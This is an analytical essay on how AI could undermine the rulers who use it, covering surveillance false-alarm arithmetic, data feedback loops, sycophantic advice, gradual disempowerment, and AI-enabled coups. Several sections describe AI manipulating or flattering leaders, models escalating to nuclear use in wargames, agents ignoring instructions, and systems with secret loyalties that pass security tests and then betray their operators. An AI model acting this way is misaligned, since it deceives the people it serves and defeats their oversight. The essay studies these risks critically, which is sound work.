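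Blank sheets of paper are harder to block because they contain no words. Protesters held them up in November 2022 during demonstrations against China's COVID-19 restrictions. According to Law, platforms use AI for the first scan but still rely on human reviewers for the final decision, especially when a post is ambiguous.

Law says it is unclear whether AI has made political control much cheaper overall. He cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. The estimate covers far more than censorship and predates most of the recent progress in AI, so it is weak evidence of how much AI saves today.

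### Why most alarms would be false

A system that looks for dissidents typically gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to choose the threshold score at which the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low threshold flags many innocent people (false positives), while a high one misses real opponents (false negatives).

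Suppose the police scan a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people. It flags about ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. A stricter threshold might catch 60% of the threats and wrongly flag one innocent person in 10,000. The system would then flag six threats and about 100 innocent people, but miss four threats.

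In general, let *r* be the share of people who are threats, *s* the share of threats the system catches, and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged person is a threat is

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When threats are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the people a system flags are not threats. If one person in 100,000 is a threat, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 of everyone else for half of the flagged people to be threats. High overall accuracy can hide this problem, because a system that never flagged anybody would correctly classify 99.999% of the population.

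Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches four more threats but flags 9,900 more innocent people, or about 2,500 for each extra threat. A ruler who thinks one conspirator could kill him may accept those false alarms, especially if each takes only an hour of police time. But people resent being mistreated. If one in 2,500 of the extra innocent people flagged became a serious opponent, the loose threshold would create about as many new threats as the extra ones it caught.

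The police could also screen in two stages, using the loose threshold first and then running a second check on everyone it flags. If the second check is also 99% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it flags nearly all ten threats and only about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people.

| Per million people scanned | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | Loose threshold plus second check |
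|---|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Threats missed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Innocent people flagged | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a threat | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

Two-stage screening is better here, but the second check needs new information, such as an interview or phone records. A second model given the same posts would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Human checks also take staff, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that they remove much of AI's speed. If each check took an officer one day, about 10,000 checks would occupy 40 officers for a year. A country of 1.4 billion people with the same share of threats would need about 56,000 officers. China could staff a yearly scan, but a weekly scan that flagged different innocent people each time would take 52 times as many officers. Law describes leaked material on surveillance technology that China exports.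 The AI flags suspicious users, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity, so the designers evidently know about the problem.

The arithmetic applies to the search for a few organisers, not to widespread discontent. If 20% of a population of one million were ready to protest, a system with 99% accuracy would correctly flag about 198,000 people and wrongly flag only 8,000. The ruler would have a fairly good picture of the discontent if the data were reliable, but he couldn't arrest a fifth of the country.

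### Health codes, Henan and Iran

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Health Code, a phone-based system used during the pandemic. It gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. The system put some people in quarantine by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. According to a March 2020 Chinese news report they cite, some of these mistakes came from a phone company's errors about where its customers had been.

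In 2022, a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province left depositors unable to get their money. When they planned to travel to a protest, local officials reportedly turned their COVID health codes red to stop them. People had deliberately entered false information, so the AI had not made a mistake, but the case shows how surveillance can mislead a central government. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have seen a health risk in Henan, when the real problem was a group of angry bank customers.

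Anastasopoulos and Lian also use the end of China's "zero COVID" policy as an example of what they call threshold whiplash, in which a government tightens control until people push back and then loosens it abruptly. Protests against the restrictions spread to several cities in November 2022, and Beijing relaxed the restrictions the most on 7 December. It also detained some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests.

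The example is weaker than it looks because the government had other reasons to change course. The economy was suffering, and officials said the latest variant was milder. People were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, and more accurate health codes would not have made the lockdowns popular. The protests do show that extensive surveillance can fail to prevent a large movement.

Iran is another example. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

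The cameras did not make people obey, but nothing suggests that they misled Iran's rulers, since anyone on the street could see women without headscarves. The rulers may have understood the public's anger well and decided to shoot people anyway. A government willing to kill thousands of people can survive a surveillance failure that would bring down a less violent one.

### How a regime's beliefs return as data

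AI can also mislead a ruler by repeating what his government already believes. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI distorts dictators' decisions and makes them more dangerous. They say that biased systems in any country can produce data that seem to confirm the bias, but that authoritarian countries have fewer critics who can point this out.

Suppose two districts are equally discontented, but last year the police happened to record 12 incidents in the northern one and 10 in the southern one. A system trained on these figures sends all the extra patrols north, where they find 10 incidents that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The next year's figures are 22 and 10, which makes the north look disloyal. Officials who already suspected the north can now cite the data, and the extra policing may eventually make people there actually disloyal.

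The best evidence for this comes from policing in the United States. Pluralistic describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave drug arrest records from Oakland, California, to PredPol, a crime prediction system. The system recommended sending police to a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood, but a national survey indicated that drug use was spread across the city and was highest near the student area by Berkeley. When Lum and Isaac simulated the arrests that would follow from these predictions and fed them back into the system, its confidence in the original recommendation increased.

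The researchers could find this bias because an independent survey existed, and they were free to publish the comparison. A dictator could commission a secret survey, but people might lie to his pollsters, and the officials who bought the system might not want to tell him it was wrong.

Censored text can have a similar effect without anyone acting on a prediction. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained simple language models on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Models trained on the two sources associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action, among other subjects. An AI system trained mainly on Baidu Baike might therefore give officials an analysis of democracy that reflects their own censorship. Officials may have little other domestic text to train on.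 Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million on the Chinese-language Wikipedia.

Officials and suppliers can distort the data further. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to hide alerts when their superiors demand stability, and to exaggerate threats when superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have a reason to overstate how well their products work. Companies also sell censorship tools. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) analysed one that a leading Chinese internet company had developed and sold.

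Surveillance could also reduce distortion. Officials may distort written reports to protect their careers, but live footage of a riot can reach the capital before a governor has decided how to describe it. This advantage depends on local officials having no control over the equipment or the data, and in Henan they did have control. Cameras also record what people do in public, so they reveal little about opinions that people are afraid to express.

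### Evidence that surveillance works

The strongest evidence against this line of argument comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined data on Chinese AI companies, government purchases and local unrest since the early 2010s. It found that unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The purchases also increased AI innovation, so the technology and the autocracy strengthened each other.

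A government that buys cameras after a protest may also hire more police, so a study like this has to separate the effects of the two. But the result is plausible because facial recognition avoids Yang's data problem. Frightened people can censor their posts, but they can't hide their faces without wearing masks. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying a known person. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had protested alone. But they say AI is much less reliable at predicting which of millions of ordinary citizens will cause trouble.

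A ruler learns from protests what people are angry about, so less unrest can leave him less informed. If cameras stop factory workers from demonstrating over unpaid wages, the central government may learn about the wages later or not at all. Beraja and colleagues could therefore be right about control and Yang about information. Rulers in China haven't completely lost this source of information. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes continuing protests over land seizures, unpaid wages, pollution and local corruption.

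Broader evidence also suggests that rulers have gained from AI so far. MindBlog's *Why does AI hinder democratization?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a paper by Chu and colleagues in *PNAS*, which found that AI and communication technology had hindered democracy in many countries over the previous ten years. Chu and colleagues argue that governments benefit more than civil society groups because governments have administrative means that make the technology more useful. The finding combines AI with other technology, so it is weak evidence about AI alone. But if bad information regularly ruined autocrats who used AI, one would expect the opposite result.

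A ruler can even benefit from a surveillance system that hardly works, as long as people believe it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. The inmates behave because they can't tell when he is watching. Similarly, someone who thinks an algorithm reads every message may delete a joke that the system would not have flagged.

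The bluff may fail once people see the system make obvious mistakes. If it succeeds, it encourages people to hide their real opinions (preference falsification), which is a problem for a ruler who wants to know them. He may still think the bluff is worthwhile, because a very harsh ruler can survive without knowing what his people think, as in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues.

### What better AI could fix

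Better AI could considerably reduce the problem of false alarms by lowering error rates. Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but only the formula is fixed, not the error rates in it. If a system caught all ten threats and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million, the police would have about 11 people to investigate, and the choice of threshold would hardly matter. Nobody has shown that a system can predict political behaviour nearly that well, and such behaviour may be too unpredictable. But cheaper AI could at least help with the second check, for instance by summarising each flagged person's records before an officer reads them.

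Better language models could also fix part of Yang's problem. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) compared ways to predict whether censors would remove a Weibo post. A version of BERT, a language model trained first on a large amount of general text and then on censorship data, did best, beating four simpler statistical models. This fits the idea that knowledge from elsewhere can partly make up for missing examples. But the test used posts that people had actually written, so it can't show how well the model would handle what they were afraid to write.

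Today's LLMs were trained on much more text, including political arguments from around the world, so a censor who starts with one already has some of the benefit that Yang got by adding Twitter posts. China's rules on training text for public chatbots needn't prevent this, because a censorship tool isn't a service offered to the public. An LLM may also figure out what a new pun means from its context, although users can keep inventing others.

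A better AI model can't recover opinions that people never express. Random mistakes about individuals tend to cancel out when a government adds up millions of posts, but fear pushes nearly everyone's statements in the same direction. Suppose 40% of people oppose the ruler and three-quarters of those opponents post something loyal. Even an AI that interpreted every post correctly would count only 10% of people as opponents. The government could correct that figure only if it knew how many people were pretending, which it can't learn from the posts.

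Even honest answers might not predict a revolt. People often decide whether to join a protest based on how many others have already joined, so they may not know in advance what they would do. Better AI also can't make a governor report truthfully or a ruler accept bad news, though it could help detect inconsistent figures.

New sources of data could help more than a better model. People tell chatbots things they would never post, so a government that could read those conversations might get a much more honest picture of public opinion than it gets from Weibo, though probably only until people found out.

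## Leaders who hand decisions to AI

The second way AI could harm its controllers is by gradually replacing them as decision-makers. A ruler keeps his title, but more and more of his decisions come from AI systems whose reasoning he can't check. He can lose power this way even if the systems give him accurate information and nobody rebels or cheats him.

Yuval Harari still thinks, as he did in 2018, that AI could strengthen dictatorships. But in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, he also warns dictators not to rush into using it. A dictatorship sends its information to one person, who makes the important decisions, so whoever controls that person controls the country. Autocrats tend to be paranoid, which makes them easy to manipulate, and Harari thinks an AI could learn to do it as easily as "stealing candy from a baby".

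As evidence, he notes that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In Chinese empires and sultanates, eunuchs, concubines and advisers knew how to exploit the ruler's fears. On this view, a dictator who uses AI to help him rule is taking on a subordinate more capable than any of these people.

Harari thinks democracies are much harder for an AI to capture than autocracies. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. In an autocracy it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

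Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning over any one decision-maker, and must win over five separate institutions in a democracy but only one person in a dictatorship. If the five institutions decide independently, its chance in the democracy is about 8%. But if all five consult the same assistant, whatever works on one will probably work on the others, and the chance could be close to 60%. The separation of powers therefore protects a democracy much less if every branch uses the same assistant.

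### Why an AI adviser differs from a courtier

An AI adviser is more like the courtiers who manipulated their rulers than the subordinates who overthrew emperors. Many of those subordinates commanded soldiers, but an AI adviser can only give advice until the ruler puts it in charge of something. The courtiers also had aims of their own, such as getting money or a throne for a nephew. An AI can't make a ruler its puppet in this sense unless it has its own aims or somebody has built it to serve theirs. Without either, it could still ruin his decisions through flattery or error.

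The persuasion experiments also give little support to the comparison with taking candy from a baby, since most of the effect faded within months. But they didn't test the effect on a ruler who consults the same system every day for years.

Paranoia could also protect a ruler, because one who trusts nobody can keep several advisers and encourage them to inform on each other. He could do the same with AI by putting each question to an American model, a Chinese one and one that his own engineers built. If each gave a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be wrong only once in 1,000 questions. Models that learned from much the same text probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much closer to one in ten. When the models disagree about something he can't check, such as whether a general is loyal, he still has to pick an answer and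 may pick the one he likes.

Democracies also give some decisions to one person. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without asking Congress or the courts, and in a crisis neither would have time to object. An AI that misled the president at that moment wouldn't need to persuade anyone else. Harari's contrast works well for slow decisions, such as budgets and laws, but poorly for the fastest and most dangerous ones.

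### What AI advice does to the people who take it

A leader who asks an AI system about his plan may simply hear that it is good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers. They found that the models endorsed what users had done 50% more often, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

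The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed one of their own real quarrels with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The last result should worry a ruler most, because it suggests that he would replace an honest system with a flattering one and think his advice had improved. The experiments dealt with private quarrels, and the result may not hold for decisions about taxes or troops. But most people who quarrel with a friend have somebody else who will tell them they are wrong, and a dictator whose staff fear him may not.

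Developers can reduce sycophancy once they know about it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained about its flattery, and said the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. A system that one ruler uses in private wouldn't have many users to report the problem.

Good advice can also make people worse at managing without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among Polish doctors. Four centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers looked at 1,443 examinations that doctors carried out without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

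The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the AI may explain only part of the drop. If the AI explains most of the drop, experienced specialists lost a noticeable part of their skill within months. The researchers could detect this because colonoscopies have results they could count. A president's judgment about whether to believe a foreign government can't be measured this way, so he and his staff could get worse at it for years without noticing.

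### AI and decisions to go to war

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could affect a government's decision to use force. In automated self-defence, the government delegates the decision in advance, so a system might respond to a cyberattack, or two underwater drones might clash, before any official hears about it. With decision support, the AI makes predictions or recommendations and a human decides.

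Some of this has begun. Contractors working with American special forces reportedly tested a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. In November 2024 Anthropic and the data company Palantir agreed to offer Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Palantir promised to help officials "in their decision-making processes". A month later OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril.

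Erskine and Miller expect leaders to give control to AI, and are not worried here about AI escaping human control. People already tend to trust and follow computer output, which researchers call automation bias. Fluent writing makes this worse, because a leader may mistake an AI system's output for considered judgment. The leader can also blame the system if a war goes badly.

Contracts and trials are limited evidence for this argument about what leaders will do. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", which is too strong. They also state flatly that LLMs don't understand or deliberate, which other researchers dispute. Their worry doesn't depend on that claim, because leaders might defer even more to a system that reasoned well nine times out of ten than to one that only seemed to reason.

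Simulated crises give some idea of the decisions AI might make for leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent.

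These numbers are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. There were few games and no human players for comparison, and a model may escalate more readily in what looks like a game. A more useful finding is that GPT-5.2 was far more restrained when a game had no deadline. An AI adviser could therefore seem cautious in tests without a deadline, then recommend escalation when a leader had little time to check its advice.

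### Why delegation is hard to undo

Suppose a foreign ministry employs 1,000 analysts and gives the work of 100 of them to AI each year. Each step saves money and produces faster reports. After one year, a minister who regretted the change could hire 100 people and have the remaining 900 train them. After ten years, she would need 1,000 new analysts, and nobody would be left to train them. The ministry would then depend on AI, although no minister had decided that it should.

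Rivals can make it risky to stop relying on AI much earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states compete because no higher authority protects them, so each has to guard against falling behind even if none wants to dominate. It lists the "erosion of control" as one way of losing control of AI, separate from people setting AI agents loose. But it also calls AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command increasingly essential to a state's strength. Its advice therefore pushes states towards the dependence that could erode control.

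The table illustrates the problem using invented numbers. Two governments each decide whether to have officials review what their AI systems do. Reviews take time, so a government that drops them gains an advantage, but mistakes become more likely for everyone. Each cell shows how much the outcome is worth to the first government over one year.

| | Rival keeps reviews | Rival drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
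| Government keeps reviews | 10 | 4 |
| Government drops reviews | 12 | 7 |

The government does better this year by dropping reviews, whatever the rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps its reviews, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival drops them. The rival faces the same choice. If both drop reviews, each gets 7, although each would have got 10 if both had kept them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors rely mainly on deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that could give it dominance. That might restrain a government that suddenly sought superiority. It would probably do little to restrain two governments that each drop a few more reviews every year, because no single step would seem worth an attack on a data centre.

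In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) describes a similar trap from a lawyer's point of view. Governments adopt AI for efficiency and growth, but as it becomes part of their basic work, withdrawing it gets "more and more difficult" and they are less able to govern it. He says authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies, and compares this to how even the strongest state can't shield itself from a global market crash.

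This claim is weaker than Harari's and rests on dependence rather than manipulation. If Veitch is right, an autocrat who adopts AI loses some control over his state, but an elected government that adopts it loses just as much. His evidence is mixed. He cites a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company wanted to become "the US government's central operating system". That shows a government coming to depend on a supplier, but the government can still cancel the contract, at least in principle.

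Veitch goes further and argues that the law can't govern autonomous AI at all, because an algorithm isn't a legal person and can't be meaningfully punished. He compares applying the law to it to reading a criminal statute to a horse. But courts have always held owners responsible for their horses, and they could treat AI the same way as long as someone identifiable runs it. His better examples are AI agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money, where a responsible owner may be difficult to find, though a head of state is unlikely to take advice from such an agent.

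### How the powerful could gain first and lose later

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence without any AI trying to seize it. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need is weaker in oil states, where a ruler can use oil revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and give less attention to everyone else. AI could weaken governments' need for their citizens in any country if it produced most of the wealth and did most of the government's work.

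Rulers would gain at first from handing decisions to AI. Officials build up their own followings, take bribes and sometimes refuse orders on principle, while AI systems would do none of this as long as the ruler controlled them. Soldiers may also refuse to fire on crowds that include their relatives, a reason that would not apply to an automated force. AI would therefore remove much of the danger that Harari's emperors faced from their subordinates.

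Kulveit and colleagues make several points that together imply the ruler could later lose control, though they don't present them as a single argument. A ruler can question a human official or send another official to check his work. If AI systems draft, interpret and carry out the laws, the work may become too complex for people to review, leaving the ruler to ask one AI what another has done. He could insist on slower methods that people understand, but that would put his state at a disadvantage against its competitors. He would still sign the laws, but the real decisions could become "disconnected from citizens and even politicians".

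A ruler who uses AI to replace the people who could refuse his orders removes a threat, but he also loses his means of checking and overruling the system. Those same people could have told him what his orders had done, or carried out a decision that the AI advised against.

Company owners could also lose control to AI. A firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers. An owner who lets AI make these choices might get richer every year while having less say in what the firm does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs. They cite the English landed aristocracy as a precedent for a powerful group losing its position. The aristocracy was far ahead when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Since that power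 went to other people, the example doesn't show that power can pass to machines.

All of this is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, which suggests that the economy still needs people about as much as it used to. They also don't say how much work AI would have to take over before rulers lost control, so it is hard to tell how close any government is to that point.

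### What it means to lose control

A leader can delegate decisions without losing control, as prime ministers do when they leave hospitals to schedule operations. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish delegation from loss of control by defining control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably.

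On their account, control has four requirements, which a prime minister who wants shorter hospital waiting times could fail to meet in different ways:

- She must be able to set the goal and change it later.
- She needs a working loop of information, decisions and action. If the waiting-time figures are wrong, everything after them goes wrong too.
- She needs enough power and flexibility to deal with whatever gets in the way, such as a flu epidemic.
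- The people and systems working for her need goals that fit hers. A scheduling system might shorten the average wait by turning away difficult patients.

Control in this sense depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. If AI takes over hospital scheduling, the prime minister loses control of the timetable but may get more of what she wants from the health service. It would be much worse if she could no longer change the goal, perhaps because nobody knew how to run the hospitals without the system.

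Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it. For example, several parties could lose control at once if two governments let automated systems respond to each other's cyberattacks, and the systems escalated until there was a war that neither government wanted. The governments and the companies that built the systems would all have lost control, but no AI would have taken power, unlike in Harari's example of a ruler who becomes an AI's puppet.

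The definition is broad enough to include losses that, as Chin and colleagues admit, have long been possible. Governments got into wars they didn't want before computers existed. AI matters here only if it makes these losses more frequent or harder to reverse, and a definition can't establish that.

### Whether reliable AI would leave leaders in charge

The most serious objection is that even if AI takes over most decisions, leaders would not suffer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as rough notes, considers what would happen if AI reliably did what its owners wanted. Leaders would then have truthful assistants far cleverer than themselves, which could warn them that they were about to lose power. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, so they could probably agree to stop. The author finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads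 of AI companies would end up powerless.

The author takes seriously the danger that ordinary citizens might still lose their influence to a small group of people, which would be very bad for populations but quite good for the leaders who controlled the AI. The author guesses, without a supporting calculation, that a future in which everyone loses power despite reliable AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unreliable AI.

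According to the notes, handing over decisions may not be a loss, since reliable AI might make them better than people do. The definition by Chin and colleagues supports this, because it counts leaders as in control if they can still set goals and get them achieved, no matter who does the work.

Rivals can keep an agreement more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly. In the table, a government gains two points in a year by dropping reviews while its rival keeps them. If the rival responds by dropping its own reviews for good, the cheater gets 12 once and 7 in every later year, while an honest government gets 10 every year. A government does at least as well by staying honest if β, the weight on the next period, is at least 0.4, so even a fairly impatient government should keep the agreement.

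That assumes the rival notices the cheating within a year. If it takes *n* years to notice, honesty is the better choice only if β*ⁿ* is at least 0.4. With a five-year delay, β has to be at least about 0.83, and a leader who expects to be out of office in three years may not care that much about the future. According to the notes, verification is also a problem, because each country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code to be sure of it, but neither country wants to let in a system that might report its secrets home.

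Kulveit replied in the discussion below the notes that AI would serve institutions, which don't always serve their leaders. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name. Centuries ago the king had a lot of say over customs revenue and could spend it, but today he has almost no say over it. An AI that faithfully served the American government might similarly reduce the president to approving whatever it recommended. An AI that obeyed the president personally would be a step towards dictatorship, so officials and citizens would resist it.

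Another participant objected that English kings didn't lose their power gently, since Charles I was executed and his son James II was overthrown. This is a good objection to the history, which looks more like a series of seizures than a slow drift, but it doesn't settle whom a government's AI should obey. If the AI obeys the leader, he stays in charge and the public has more to fear. If it obeys the law and the institution, he loses some power, though in a democracy that may be what the public wants.

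Leaders may also never get truthful AI. One possibility raised in the notes is that companies will sell flattering systems because customers prefer them, and Cheng's experiments suggest that customers do. A president can afford to commission an honest system, but will only do so if he wants one. According to another reply, a leader might understand the danger and still accept it in exchange for a lifetime of wealth and power before the AI took over.

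Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) disputes the argument on different grounds. It questions whether humans were ever in control, and finds no real argument that AI systems would act together against people. American and Chinese systems, for example, seem unlikely to cooperate much. An individual has always been helpless against a society united against him, but societies rarely unite in this way, so the post predicts "checks and balances forever".

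This objection is stronger against Harari than against Kulveit and colleagues. If AI systems don't collude, a ruler can use one to check another. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion. Two rival shops can both replace their cashiers with machines without conspiring, and competition may make it happen sooner.

The argument that leaders will lose power therefore needs more than the claim that AI will do most of the work. It could also assume that AI stays slightly unreliable, in ways its owners don't notice or don't mind. For example, AI systems can already be sycophantic, and some agents have ignored their instructions. According to the notes, this unreliability may not last, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it. That depends on whether those systems are reliable enough themselves.

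If AI does become fully reliable, the argument holds only if leaders can't enforce an agreement with their rivals, or if they choose AI that serves the institution above them. In either case, going back must also have become too difficult by the time the harm is obvious. Leaders could test that last condition fairly easily. A government could have its staff work without the AI for a week each year and compare their work with the year before, much as the Polish researchers compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI.

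## Hidden loyalties in AI systems

The third way AI could harm its controllers is by being secretly loyal to someone else. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), the AI could be loyal to a foreign government, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor.

Calling an AI system "loyal" describes only what it does. One reader of *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), an essay by the researcher Dave Banerjee, objected that the idea is hard to apply to LLMs because they lack the continuity people have. But if somebody built a minister's intelligence system to understate a neighbouring country's military strength, the minister would be in danger whether or not "loyalty" is the right word.

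### How a few people could take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take power or refuse to give it up, including in an established democracy. The leader of a coup needs soldiers who will obey him and officials who will keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do their work, he would no longer need their agreement.

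They describe three things that would make this more likely. The first is AI that is loyal to an institution's leader. A president might replace soldiers, investigators and civil servants with systems that follow his orders instead of the law. He could do this openly, presenting it as a way to save money.

The second is secret loyalties. Military robots might pass every security test and then join a coup after the army deploys them. The plotters might not need many robots, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. If AI systems build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

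The third is exclusive access to powerful systems. A few people in a company or government might be the only ones able to use AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it to gain power gradually, until nobody could stop them. This is the only one of the three that partly exists already. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says that companies use the most capable AI agents internally. But having a somewhat better model than the public for a few months is far from enough to take over a country.

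A plotter would also be taking a risk. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotter would have to trust AI to seize power for him and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. He could therefore lose everything to an AI that had its own aims or served someone else.

### Why the ruler is exposed too

A ruler who replaces his officers with AI loses people who might have refused to help his rivals. He then depends on whoever trains, updates and runs the AI. Those who trained it could have given it a secret loyalty. Those who update it could change it after his experts have tested it. Those who run it on their computers could read his questions or switch it off.

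Suppose a ruler has ten commanders, and a coup needs six of them. If each has a 20% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that at least six join is about 0.6%. Suppose he then replaces them all with copies of one AI model, which has a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to a rival. Each copy is a quarter as likely to betray him as a commander was, but the copies would all do so together, so the risk of a coup rises to 5%. Real officers influence each other, which makes 0.6% too low, but a plotter still has to approach them one by one, and any of them might report the plot.

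Heads of state are more exposed to hidden loyalties than the owners of AI companies, who can at least inspect how their own models were trained. Banerjee worries mainly about company leaders planting hidden loyalties, but owners could also be victims if one of their engineers or a foreign intelligence service planted one. Banerjee expects several governments to have secret access to leading AI companies by the time AI can do most AI research.

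Governments already use a lot of AI. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used it daily or several times a week. It also reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures are weak evidence of how many important decisions depend on AI, since the 64% includes employees who regularly use a chatbot to tidy up emails.

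### Guards who can overthrow their ruler

Rulers had a version of this problem long before AI. An army strong enough to defeat a ruler's enemies is also strong enough to overthrow him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

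McMahon and Slantchev argue that a dangerous enemy can keep a general loyal to his ruler. A general who overthrows the ruler must then face the same enemy himself, and he gains nothing if the enemy wins. Their argument contradicts the usual conclusion that a ruler has most to fear from his army when a serious threat forces him to strengthen it.

In their model, a force of strength *S* beats an opponent of strength *X* with probability *S*/(*S* + *X*). The army has strength *S*, which depends on both its resources and the general's competence. The ruler's own guard has strength 1, and the enemy has strength *T*. The general gets 1 if he ends up in power, *b* if he serves the ruler and defeats the enemy, and 0 if he loses to either opponent. Attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

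*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*.

The left side is the value of loyalty. The right side reflects that he has to beat the ruler's guard and then the enemy. The table gives the results when *b* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.3.

| Army's strength | Enemy's strength | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Army's chance against the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 80% |
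| 4 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 33% |

With the larger army, the general attempts a coup only if the enemy is weak. A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can prevent a coup by keeping the larger army against a strong enemy and halving it against a weak one. If only the general knows, keeping the larger army exposes the ruler to a coup when the enemy is weak, while halving it cuts his chance of beating a strong enemy from 50% to 33%. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from this difference in knowledge, not from the threat itself.

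The company that supplies a ruler's AI is in a similar position to the general, because it knows much more than the ruler does about what it has built. But a foreign company may have less reason to stay loyal, since it does not have to live in the country and defend it after a coup, as the general does. If a foreign government planted the secret loyalty, that government may be the enemy the AI was supposed to guard against.

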